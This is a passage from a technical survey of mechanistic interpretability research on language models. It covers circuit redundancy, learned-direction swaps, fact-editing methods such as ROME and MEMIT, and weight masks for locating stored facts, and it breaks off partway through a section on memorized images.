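A path also doesn't show which of its layers supplies "German" and which only prepare the vector for the next step. Each step is a whole layer, including its attention heads and MLP block. The search always takes the longest jump available, so it may miss other paths, including shorter ones. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses the second paths in ordinary runs. The depth of these paths also depends on the test. When the skipped layers received an earlier version of the correct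 name instead of another person's activations, the second paths ended about three to four layers later, although their length hardly changed.

### A circuit with backup parts

Wang and colleagues also found this kind of redundancy in one of the most detailed studies of a circuit. They wanted to explain how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes the sentence about Mary and John. The model scored the correct name higher than the other 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

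They worked backwards from the output with path patching. Ordinary patching changes everything that comes after a component, whereas path patching changes only what the component sends along a chosen route. A researcher can therefore measure what one head contributes directly to the final scores, then look for the heads that influence it. This led to a circuit of 26 heads that carries out three main steps:

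1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Others use this signal to steer attention away from "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

With every head outside the circuit set to an average activation, the model retained 87% of the score difference. The researchers also used the circuit to design inputs that would make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence should cause errors. Adding such a sentence raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

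When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers together, the score difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the name, including some that barely did so in a normal run. The researchers identified eight of these "backup name movers". Anyone relying on ablation alone might have concluded that the original name movers were unimportant.

They suggested that the backups might result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar self-repair in language models trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, a later layer compensated. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the later components made up for about 70% of the loss. For example, if an attention layer adds 2 to the score of "German" and later layers replace 1.4, the ablation shows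 a loss of only 0.6. Researchers can detect this compensation by comparing a component's direct contribution with the effect of removing it.

Self-repair can also happen without a second copy of the information. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP blocks tend to lower the score of the leading answer. If "German" becomes less dominant after an ablation, these blocks may lower its score less, which would hide part of the damage.

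Wang and colleagues found two heads that work against the correct name in a similar way. Such heads make it hard to judge a circuit by its performance, because leaving them out raises the score difference and can offset the loss from missing heads that help. The circuit failed a stricter test. Removing the same heads from a complete circuit and from the whole model should leave the two with similar scores. This held for random groups of heads, but a search for the worst groups found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference.

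### Learned directions

Patching a whole layer's vector from Deneuve to Merkel swaps everything the layer represents about the two women, including their nationalities and professions. Patching one neuron may change too little. Distributed alignment search, introduced by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns which directions to swap:

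h_new = h_Merkel + RᵀR(h_Deneuve − h_Merkel)

The rows of R are a few perpendicular directions of length 1. The formula replaces Merkel's values along these directions with Deneuve's and leaves the rest of her vector unchanged. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts R until the swaps have the desired effect. If the goal is to isolate mother tongue, for example, the swap should change the answer about Merkel's language to "French" without changing the answer about her profession. The researcher then tests the learned directions on people not in the training data.

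Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that a swap can have the right effect through a route the model does not normally use. A network with three neurons is enough to show how. Let x be 1 for a German speaker and −1 for a French speaker, and let the neurons and the output be:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first neuron carries the language but has no influence on the output. The second could influence the output but is always zero. The third does all the work. Now swap the part of the vector along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2:

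| | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Merkel | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Deneuve | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Merkel after the swap | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

The output changes from German to French, although the third neuron still has its value for German. The swap turns the difference in the first neuron into activity in the second, which is never active in an ordinary run. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the model uses the learned direction to represent the language. Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the task with Mary and John and in factual recall.

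Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it covers explanations that most researchers would accept. A direction spread over many neurons will usually have some part that later layers ignore, even if the model uses the rest. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

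Researchers can test for dormant routes by removing the part of a direction that later layers ignore and repeating the swap. In the example, this leaves only the second neuron, which is zero for both people, so the swap no longer has any effect. If an effect survives this test, a dormant route is a less likely explanation for it. Learned directions can still be useful, but an accurate swap is weaker evidence of storage than it appears.

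### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Researchers usually test a new method on their own choice of tasks, which makes the results hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark as a common test, with four tasks and five models. The tasks include the sentences with two names, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

One part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the model's components or connections, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits of many sizes, so a method cannot do well by choosing one convenient size. One score rewards circuits that perform the task well, and the other rewards circuits whose performance matches the whole model's. A circuit that leaves out the heads that make "Mary" less likely may therefore do well on the first score and badly on the second.

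The best results came from attribution methods, such as those that use gradients to estimate a patch's effect, and from methods that train a mask. A mask gives each connection a number that sets how much of its normal signal gets through. Training turns off as many connections as possible without changing the model's behaviour. Because training adjusts all the connections together, it can capture some interactions that single ablations miss.

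The other part compares methods for finding a particular variable within a layer's vector, such as which answer option is correct. The benchmark swaps the part of the vector that each method selects and checks whether the output changes as it should. Distributed alignment search did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual entries of the vector. The comparison somewhat favours distributed alignment search because it trains on swaps like those in the test, whereas a sparse autoencoder only learns to reconstruct activations. A high score also can't rule out the problem Makelov and colleagues described, since a swap through a dormant route would produce the same output.

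## Rewriting a fact at a chosen layer

Researchers can change a model's weights instead of patching its activations. If an edit to one matrix in layer 17 makes the model give "French" as Angela Merkel's mother tongue, without side effects, that does not necessarily mean layer 17 stored the original fact.

Concluding that a layer stores a fact because an edit there succeeded assumes that the same edit would have failed at a layer that did not store the fact. If an edit works equally well at layers 5, 17 and 25, its success at layer 17 is little evidence that the fact is stored there.

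### A new entry in an associative memory

Meng and colleagues concluded from causal tracing that middle-layer MLP blocks recall facts at the last token of a subject's name, and they developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test this. ROME edits the second matrix of one MLP block, W, which it treats as a linear associative memory. The columns of W are the value vectors of the block's neurons.

"Key" and "value" have a different meaning here than in the formula for single neurons. The key k is the list of all the block's neuron activations at the end of a name, and the value v is the block's whole output there, so v = Wk. In GPT-2 XL, k has 6,400 entries and v has 1,600, so W contains about 10 million weights. To change Merkel's mother tongue to French, ROME takes three steps:

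1. Run the model on her name after 50 short random texts, and average the neurons' activations at the last token of the name. This gives the key k\*.
2. Search for an output vector v\* that would make the model answer "French" if the block produced it at that token. The search also penalizes changes in what the model predicts after "Angela Merkel is a", to preserve the rest of what it associates with her.
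3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K be the keys already in the memory and the columns of V their values. ROME solves:

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

If W already fits the old pairs as well as any matrix can, adding an update Δ raises the squared error by exactly ‖ΔK‖². Minimizing this under the constraint, with a Lagrange multiplier Λ, gives ΔC = Λk\*ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives Δ, and the constraint then determines Λ:

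Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Nobody has a list of all the keys in a model's memory, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from activations on a sample of Wikipedia text.

A memory with two inputs and two outputs can illustrate the update. Let the first output stand for German and the second for French, and let both W and C be the identity matrix. Merkel's key is (1, 0), so the memory returns (1, 0), which means German. The edit should make it return (0, 1), which means French. Then v\* − Wk\* is (−1, 1), the denominator is 1, and the new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

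| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Merkel: (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Deneuve: (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| A third person: (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit leaves Catherine Deneuve's answer alone because her key is perpendicular to Merkel's. The third person's key overlaps with Merkel's, so that person receives 60% of the same change and loses the German part of the output entirely. This is interference, and in general another key k receives the following share of the change:

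(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The matrix C moves the interference away from directions that are common among the stored keys and toward rarer ones. Suppose the edited key is (0.6, 0.8). With C equal to the identity, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) receive 60% and 80% of the change. If the stored keys vary more along the second axis, so that C has 1 and 4 on its diagonal, the shares become 115% and 38%.

The search for v\* can return any vector that makes the rest of the model output "French", so it could succeed at a layer that had no part in the original answer. The procedure does not locate the weights that produced "German".

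### Paraphrases and neighbouring facts

To evaluate ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts to insert into a model, with paraphrases and with prompts about similar subjects. For Merkel, the similar subjects would be other people whose mother tongue is German. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. On the similar subjects, the old answer should remain the more probable. The table shows the percentages for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL:

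| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Only ROME did well on all three measures. On GPT-J, a larger model, it scored 99.9, 99.1 and 78.9. The scores are lenient, since the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. On the edited prompt, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by 97.9 percentage points on average, but on paraphrases the margin was 62.7 points.

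The edits also affected longer texts. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text in which he worked with a physician and invented a vaccine. The edit did not change the field the model gave for Robert Millikan, another physicist. However, the edits worked in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its answer to a prompt about Seattle's iconic landmark.

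Meng and colleagues then applied ROME at different layers and token positions. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18 of 48, close to the peak of causal tracing. The researchers took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. But they also conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit at layer 18 can succeed even when the original fact is in layer 14.

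### Many facts over several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to many facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several MLP blocks, the fourth to the ninth of GPT-J's 28 layers, so that the last of them produces the required outputs. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the update for each layer as:

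Δ = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

In this formula, K contains only the new keys, M contains their target values, and C summarizes the old keys. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes MEMIT as relaxing ROME's constraint. ROME requires the new key to produce exactly the new value, while MEMIT weighs errors on new facts against errors on old ones. In the two-by-two example, this formula would give Merkel's key the output (0.5, 0.5), halfway between German and French.

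Interference accumulates as more facts are edited. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit facts in GPT-J one after another, drawing on 2,000 CounterFact examples. The score for similar subjects fell continuously with both MEMIT and ROME, but GPT-J lost only about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME.

MEMIT edits several layers together, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about where a fact is stored. A successful edit shows at most that changing six blocks together is enough to rewrite the fact, and the researchers chose those blocks from average tracing results, not separately for each fact.

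### Whether tracing predicts where edits work

Tracing and editing results can agree on average even when they are unrelated for individual facts. Suppose edits work best at layer 6 for every fact, while tracing peaks at layer 3 for half of the facts and at layer 9 for the other half. Both averages would be centred on layer 6, but tracing would not help choose which layer to edit for a given fact.

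Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared the two fact by fact. They selected 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For many of these, causal tracing pointed outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for example to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The researchers applied ROME to each fact at nine layers between the first and the last, and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved:

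rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

If an edit raises the probability of "French" from 0.02 to 0.96, the score is 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96. Tracing restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time and measured what fraction of the lost probability came back, using the token position with the largest effect at each layer.

If edits work where the model stores a fact, the rewrite score should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also used regression to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could explain:

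| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These percentages partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably came from failures at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But the near-uniform success is also evidence against inferring where a fact is stored from where an edit works, because an edit that works at almost every layer cannot single one out.

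The result also held for paraphrase scores and scores on similar subjects, as well as for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a localization method that sets activations to zero. Still, both models were small by current standards, with at most 6 billion parameters, and the tests covered only short English statements.

### Making the edit more like the trace

Tracing might still be useful for a different kind of edit. Inserting a new answer may not require any contact with the old one, whereas erasing the old answer should. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four variants of the task. Applied to Merkel, the five tasks would be:

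| Task | Prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Normal | Make "French" more probable |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the name |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "German" less probable |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "German" more probable |
| Fact forcing | Noise added to the name | Make "German" more probable |

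Fact forcing is the task most like causal tracing, because both start from a noisy name and try to bring back the right answer. The researchers combined the tasks with four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT over five layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five, with a limit on how far the weights could move. The five-layer methods could match the five layers that tracing restored.

The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average in these experiments, leaving much more for tracing to explain than in the first one. Yet adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points, which was statistically significant but too little to be useful in choosing a layer. Even in this case, a researcher would do better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle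 layer.

Fact erasure is the most informative of these tasks. If tracing had found the only place that held "German", edits there should have been especially good at removing it, but they were not. The experiment cannot show whether tracing missed the site, the fact had several sites, or the edits suppressed the answer somewhere downstream.

### Why an edit can work away from the fact

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a run carries information about the answer, whereas editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer may override what the others contribute. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some happen to.

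They point out a difficulty with their own explanation. Later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and swapping the layers of a transformer can damage it badly, so the layer at which information enters ought to matter. Meng and colleagues had supported the idea that middle layers are interchangeable by citing other work that found little change when layers were swapped.

Tracing did help with the choice of token. It drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other positions. Hase and colleagues defend tracing on this ground, though they note that comparing token positions fact by fact would give stronger evidence than an average.

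In 2026, Hochman and colleagues proposed a more specific explanation, based on their finding that a name has to pass through several layers before the model can recall a fact about it. An edit at any of these layers might succeed, whether or not that layer supplies the fact. In their Merkel example, layer 4 is one of them, so an edit there could redirect the rest of the computation towards "French", even if the original "German" came from layer 8.

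This explains why an edit can work at several early layers, but it does not easily explain why edits also work at late layers. In the two models studied, names needed no further processing after layer 5 or 8 on average, but ROME worked well in GPT-J as late as layer 25 of 28. Layer 25 is unlikely to be a necessary step in processing a name, so overriding seems the better explanation there, although this compares different models. Researchers could test the proposal directly by editing layers on and off a fact's path in the same model.

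### Edits at randomly chosen heads

An edit might also succeed because the editing method is powerful enough to work at almost any site. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this with attention heads and truthfulness instead of MLP blocks and facts. They started from an earlier method that trains a probe on each of the 1,024 heads of a 7-billion-parameter model to distinguish true from false answers. The method then adds a fixed vector to the output of each of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, which makes the model's answers more truthful.

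When Wang and Veitch applied the same method to 16 random sets of 16 heads, the results were much worse, often with no noticeable improvement in truthfulness. This initially made the selected heads seem special. But the method calculates its vectors from the same activations that the probes use, so heads with poor probes may also get poor vectors. Those heads would then look unimportant even if a better vector would work there.

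Wang and Veitch removed this disadvantage by training the best intervention they could find for each set of heads. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. In each layer, the addition to the residual stream was:

(a · o) Σₕ Wₕbₕ

The vector o joins the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and a sets the strength of the intervention on a given input. For each head h, bₕ is the vector added to its output, and Wₕ is the matrix that maps that output into the residual stream. Setting bₕ to zero for all other heads confines the intervention to the chosen ones. Training raised the probability of true answers relative to false ones.

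Training interventions on the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training the output matrices of all the heads. The random sets often did just as well, so this result is not strong evidence that the selected heads in particular control truthfulness. The researchers then trained interventions on 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of the 24 matched the result of training the whole set. None of the five had an accurate probe.

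The single-head result is slightly less local than it sounds. The intervention changes only one head's output, but the strength of the change depends on a · o, which combines the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so information from other heads can affect when the intervention acts. Truthfulness is also a broad tendency, which may be easier to control from many places than a single fact about one person is.

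Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit by itself provides little or no evidence that a site encodes the behaviour. The selected heads kept a slight advantage when the test was to rank fixed answers instead of writing new ones, so they may be special in some narrower sense. The experiment also suggests that a researcher who edits Merkel's mother tongue at a chosen site should, as a control, put the same effort into finding the best edit at random sites, since weak edits there would make the chosen site look better by comparison.

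### Facts that should change together

If an edit replaced the model's only record of Merkel's mother tongue, every answer that draws on that record should change. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test such consequences. If the edit makes French her mother tongue, some of its tests would look like this:

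- **Another name for the subject:** the mother tongue of Angela Dorothea Merkel should also become French.
- **A fact about the new answer:** the language family of Merkel's mother tongue should change from Germanic to Romance.
- **A route through another person:** the mother tongue of Joachim Sauer's wife should become French, because he is married to Merkel.
- **Other facts about the subject:** Merkel's birthplace should still be Hamburg.

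Two further tests cover logical rules (if A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling) and relations with several correct answers, where adding one should not remove the rest. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the original prompt, and only questions that relied on facts the model could already produce before the edit. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and a third editing method averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy, depending on the model and the type of fact.

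The edits carried over to other names for the subject with at least 86.8% accuracy. They did much worse on questions that required another step. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 37.9% on facts about the new answer and 37.7% on questions that identified the subject through someone else. It also often failed to preserve other facts about the subject, scoring 37.6%.

Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights, and beat ROME by 29 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The model could therefore often work out the consequences of a new fact, but changing the weights did not supply the fact in a form it could use to do this.

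Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 wrong answers after ROME edits to each of three models. The model gave its original answer in only 20.5% to 27% of cases, as it would if the edit hadn't affected that question. More often it gave a different wrong answer, unrelated text, or something like "unknown". Many of the failures were therefore new errors introduced by the edit.

Newer methods have not solved the hardest of these problems. *SUIT* (2025) compared its own method with MEMIT and another recent method, AlphaEdit, on 100 edits about well-known subjects. SUIT and AlphaEdit scored 100% on other names for the subject. All three methods scored zero on questions that identified the subject through another person, such as the one about Sauer's wife.

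The design of ROME suggests one reason. The activations at the end of Merkel's name trigger the edit, and a question about Sauer's wife does not contain that name. Even if the model works out that the wife is Merkel, it may do so in a layer above the edited one, where the new pair can no longer have an effect. The edit would then have changed what the model does when it reads the name, but not the other ways it can retrieve the fact.

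*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) links whether an edit carries over to other facts to the weights that facts share. It computed the gradient of each fact, which shows how the weights would have to change to make that fact more probable. An edit tended to carry over to a second fact when that fact's gradient pointed in a similar direction to the edited fact's. Facts could therefore change together even if they were logically unrelated or contradictory, and facts that should have changed together might not.

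The edited layer may have stored the original fact even if the edit does not carry over to related questions, because the model might store Merkel's mother tongue in one place and its consequences in others. But the failure does show that the edit did not change a single record that the model uses for every question that depends on her mother tongue.

### Fine-tuning a band of layers

ROME and MEMIT use a formula to choose the new weights. Training a band of layers on examples of a fact shows whether other ways of changing the weights work best at the same depth. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (July 2026), Ramnauth and Scassellati taught 25 new facts to Llama-3.1-8B, using eight training examples for each. They applied LoRA either to all layers or to a band near the start, middle or end of the model.

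They measured accuracy on direct and reworded questions (acquisition), on new uses of the fact (transfer), and on similar questions where the fact should not apply (boundedness). The early and late bands gave very different results:

| Layers trained | Acquisition | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 89.6% | 82.0% |
| Early | 32.4% | 20.4% |
| Late | 52.1% | 63.1% |

Of the three bands of layers, training the late one worked best. It also scored 23.8 percentage points higher on boundedness than training all the layers, so the model applied the new facts less often where they did not belong. Training all the layers adjusts more weights, but the main patterns largely held when the researchers matched the number of adjustable weights. Late layers also did better than early ones on transfer in all five models they tested.

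MEMIT's layers in GPT-J all lie in the first third of the model, so the two approaches favour different depths. One possible reason is that ROME and MEMIT act on the subject's name, which later layers must still process, whereas LoRA changes the processing of every token. In a late layer, LoRA can directly raise the answer's score at the end of the prompt. If so, the best layer to change depends on the method as well as the model. The new facts in this experiment also replaced no earlier version, so there was no original storage site to find.

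Ramnauth and Scassellati also found that other kinds of learning worked best at other depths, with new words for existing concepts, for example, easiest to learn in early layers. They describe the pattern as a guide to where interventions work and caution against reading it as a map of separate modules, since a model transforms and reuses information throughout its depth.

### What a successful edit shows

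A successful edit shows that later components respond to the edited site and that some change there is enough to produce the new answer. If the edit also works on paraphrases and leaves answers about similar subjects unchanged, the site must receive enough information to tell one subject from another. An MLP block at the end of Merkel's name meets both conditions whether or not its weights originally supplied "German".

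A successful edit would be better evidence that a site stores a fact if equally well-optimized edits failed at other sites, and if an independent method predicted which site would work for each fact. Hase and colleagues found neither pattern for facts in GPT-J, and Wang and Veitch found that edits at random sites could match edits at selected ones in changing truthfulness. Still, these results do not show that facts are spread throughout a model. If a change at a later layer can override an earlier one, edits would succeed at many layers even if a single layer held the whole fact.

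This may not matter to a developer who only wants the model to say "French", provided the edit holds up on the questions users ask. But if the aim is to delete the fact, a successful edit is not enough, because the weights that originally produced "German" could remain unchanged in another layer.

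## Removing weights to see what is lost

A researcher can remove parts of the model until it no longer identifies German as Angela Merkel's mother tongue. If removing a small set of weights destroys that answer and nothing else, the model may store the fact in those weights. Even a small model has too many possible sets to test one by one, so researchers train a mask that switches each weight, neuron or attention head on or off.

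### Learning which weights to remove

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, trained masks on GPT-2 models while keeping the models' weights fixed. The masked model replaced each weight θᵢ with (1 − mᵢ)θᵢ, so a mask value mᵢ of 1 removed the weight.

An optimizer can't adjust a switch gradually, because it has only two positions. Behind each switch there is therefore an adjustable number lᵢ. A sigmoid function turns lᵢ, plus some random noise, into a score between 0 and 1, and the switch is on if the score exceeds 0.5. The forward run uses the on-off value, while the backward run computes gradients as if the model had used the score. Training minimizes a weighted sum of four terms:

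- **Suppression:** how far the damaged model's predictions on the target facts are from giving every word in the vocabulary the same probability.
- **Other facts:** how far its predictions on unrelated facts have moved from the original model's.
- **Ordinary text:** the same comparison on general text.
- **Size:** the average of σ(lᵢ), which falls as the mask selects fewer weights.

The suppression term requires the mask to remove more than the Merkel fact. A model that had lost only that fact would still give language names a high probability after "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". To make "German" no more likely than "soup", the mask must also disrupt whatever leads the model to predict a language, at least on this prompt.

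The main targets were seven groups of 11 to 19 related facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. A typical prompt of this kind is "A house is a", with the answer "building". Bayazit and colleagues searched only the upper half of the layers and measured perplexity on the right word (higher is worse). The table shows the average changes for GPT-2 small:

| Removed | Share of the searched weights | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
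|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original perplexity) | 0% | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Weights chosen by the mask | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Neurons chosen by the mask | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The weight masks were effective and specific. The neuron masks suppressed the target facts even more strongly, but they damaged other facts more than removing random neurons did. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that superposition is the cause, since removing a neuron that helps with several facts affects all of them.

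A mask of 1.4% is small compared with the model but large for the number of facts it suppresses. The upper half of GPT-2 small has about 42 million searchable weights, so the mask removes roughly 600,000 weights to suppress at most 19 facts. At the two bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, storing those facts would take far fewer weights.

The suppression carried over to 20 phrasings the search had not used, where perplexity on three groups of target facts rose by between 492 and 917. But the original model's perplexity on the less favourable phrasings already averaged 3,231, so the relative increase was much smaller than on the original prompts.

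Bayazit and colleagues also checked whether further training could restore the knowledge. They removed the weights that a mask had selected for facts relevant to 363 multiple-choice questions, then trained the damaged model on other questions from the same test. When they trained only the output head, accuracy on the 363 questions was 22.8%, compared with 37.2% for the undamaged model and 20% for guessing. When they trained all the weights, the damaged model was only 3.6 percentage points worse than the undamaged one. The model had either kept some of the knowledge elsewhere or learned another way to answer.

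### Different masks for the same facts

If a mask showed where the model stores a fact, repeating the search should find roughly the same weights. Bayazit and colleagues repeated it for the same facts with different random seeds, and the masks overlapped by only 3% to 4%, measured as the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either.

They then combined three masks for the same group of facts:

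| Removed from GPT-2 small | Target facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| One mask (average) | +379.1 | +0.7 |
| All weights in any of the three masks | +1,984.4 | +44.9 |
| Only the weights in all three masks | +7.9 | +3.7 |

The weights common to all three masks hardly matter by themselves, so the masks do not share a small core that holds the facts. Removing any one mask did a lot of damage, so the masks don't look like full copies of the facts either. If they were, the other two would still supply the answer.

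A product shows how this can happen. If y = a × b × c, setting any one factor to zero sets y to zero, so three searches could return three different factors. Each would be necessary, but none would contain the whole answer. Similarly, the masks may cut one computation at different points, though partial copies of a fact could produce much the same pattern.

Bayazit and colleagues offer some evidence that the masks are not arbitrary. When they removed a few more weights in addition to the mask, the model did not suddenly recover the facts, as it might if the effect depended on removing an exact combination of weights. This supports the claim that the damage is robust. It does not show that the weights in the mask contribute more than other weights to recalling these facts when nothing is removed, and the low overlap gives good reason to doubt that they do.

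### One fact in several question formats

Elhelo and colleagues adapted this method to test whether a model uses the same components for a fact however someone asks about it. Their masks cover MLP neurons and attention heads instead of single weights, and each one targets one fact in one format. They minimize:

loss = necessity + sufficiency + specificity + 10 × size

Necessity is the squared difference between the probability of the right answer after removal and the probability expected by chance, which is 0 for an open question and 0.25 for a question with four options. Removing the Merkel mask for multiple choice should therefore make the model guess among the languages offered, without losing the ability to choose an option. The next two terms similarly penalize a set that fails to restore the answer or that affects other facts or formats.

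In a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy fell by 10% to 93% on the target and changed by at most 2% elsewhere, similar to the results for OLMo-2-7B. Where target accuracy fell least, the search found little that it could remove without harming something else.

Some formats were consistently easier to separate than others. Elhelo and colleagues calculated a score by averaging the share of accuracy that survived on the target, the change on other facts and the change in other formats. A perfectly separate set scores 0. Formats in which the model produces an answer averaged 0.11, while those in which it judges or selects one averaged 0.21.

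Even when one format's mask was allowed to reuse another's components, the neurons selected for two formats overlapped by only 5%, compared with 0.4% for random neurons from the same layers. But two searches for the same format might also select different neurons. The neuron masks of Bayazit and colleagues overlapped by 34% to 44% across seeds, and if the same held here, the 5% overlap would reflect a real difference between formats. This comparison is necessary because changing the seed alone can produce low overlap, as it did for the weight masks, which overlapped by only 3% to 4%.

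The specificity term also steers the search away from anything that several formats share, so the search can find parts that matter for only one format but cannot show that no common store exists. Elhelo and colleagues answer that removing a common store would damage the fact in every format, and removing the parts that read from it for one format would damage every fact in that format, but their masks did neither. They argue that if a component reads out only one fact for only one format, it already encodes which fact it serves, so calling it storage or access makes no difference. The distinction still matters for deletion, because a store that the search avoided could remain available to other formats.

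### When a fact appears in each format

The training evidence does not depend on masks. In nearly half of the cases that Elhelo and colleagues tested in the 7-billion-parameter model, a fact known in one format did not appear on time in another. They compared six formats: completing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right option, choosing the wrong option, and judging a statement true or false. Facts that the model could already produce in a sentence, a blank or an open answer appeared on time in other formats in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the pair of formats. Facts that it could only select or judge did so in 3% to 42% of cases, excluding pairs where the second format was judging a statement true or false.

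A single store whose facts vary in strength could explain part of this asymmetry. A model with a weak association between Merkel and German might be able to choose "German" from four options but not produce the word unaided. This explanation works less well for the many failures in the other direction.

Elhelo and colleagues also tested whether the log-probability of a correct answer is the sum of one number for the fact and another for the format. It was not, and the interaction between fact and format explained 23% of the variance in the final model. This is weaker evidence against a single store than the timing results, because the upper limit on probability produces some interaction by itself. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so a well-known fact has little room to improve in an easy format.

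A model that reasons before answering seems to use components for several formats. Elhelo and colleagues asked a Gemma model which country a landmark is in. Removing the components for the tested format cut accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. They also removed the components for a different format, choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy most. This cut accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11% to 31% for reasoned answers.

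They conclude that reasoning uses the other formats' components. Alternatively, a long answer may depend on more of the model, so any removal would harm it more. Removing random sets of components of the same size would test this.

### Memorized pictures

Memorized training examples are easier to study than facts, because researchers can plant examples that a network can get right only by memorizing them. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, gave 10% of the pictures in standard image collections a random wrong label. If a network calls one particular photograph of a cat a truck, as its label did, it must have memorized that photograph. Earlier work had placed such memories in the last layers, and three tests by layer contradicted this:

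1. **Gradients.** The researchers measured how strongly correctly and wrongly labelled pictures pushed on each layer's weights during training. The wrongly labelled tenth pushed about as hard in total as all the rest, generally in the opposite direction, but no layer stood out.
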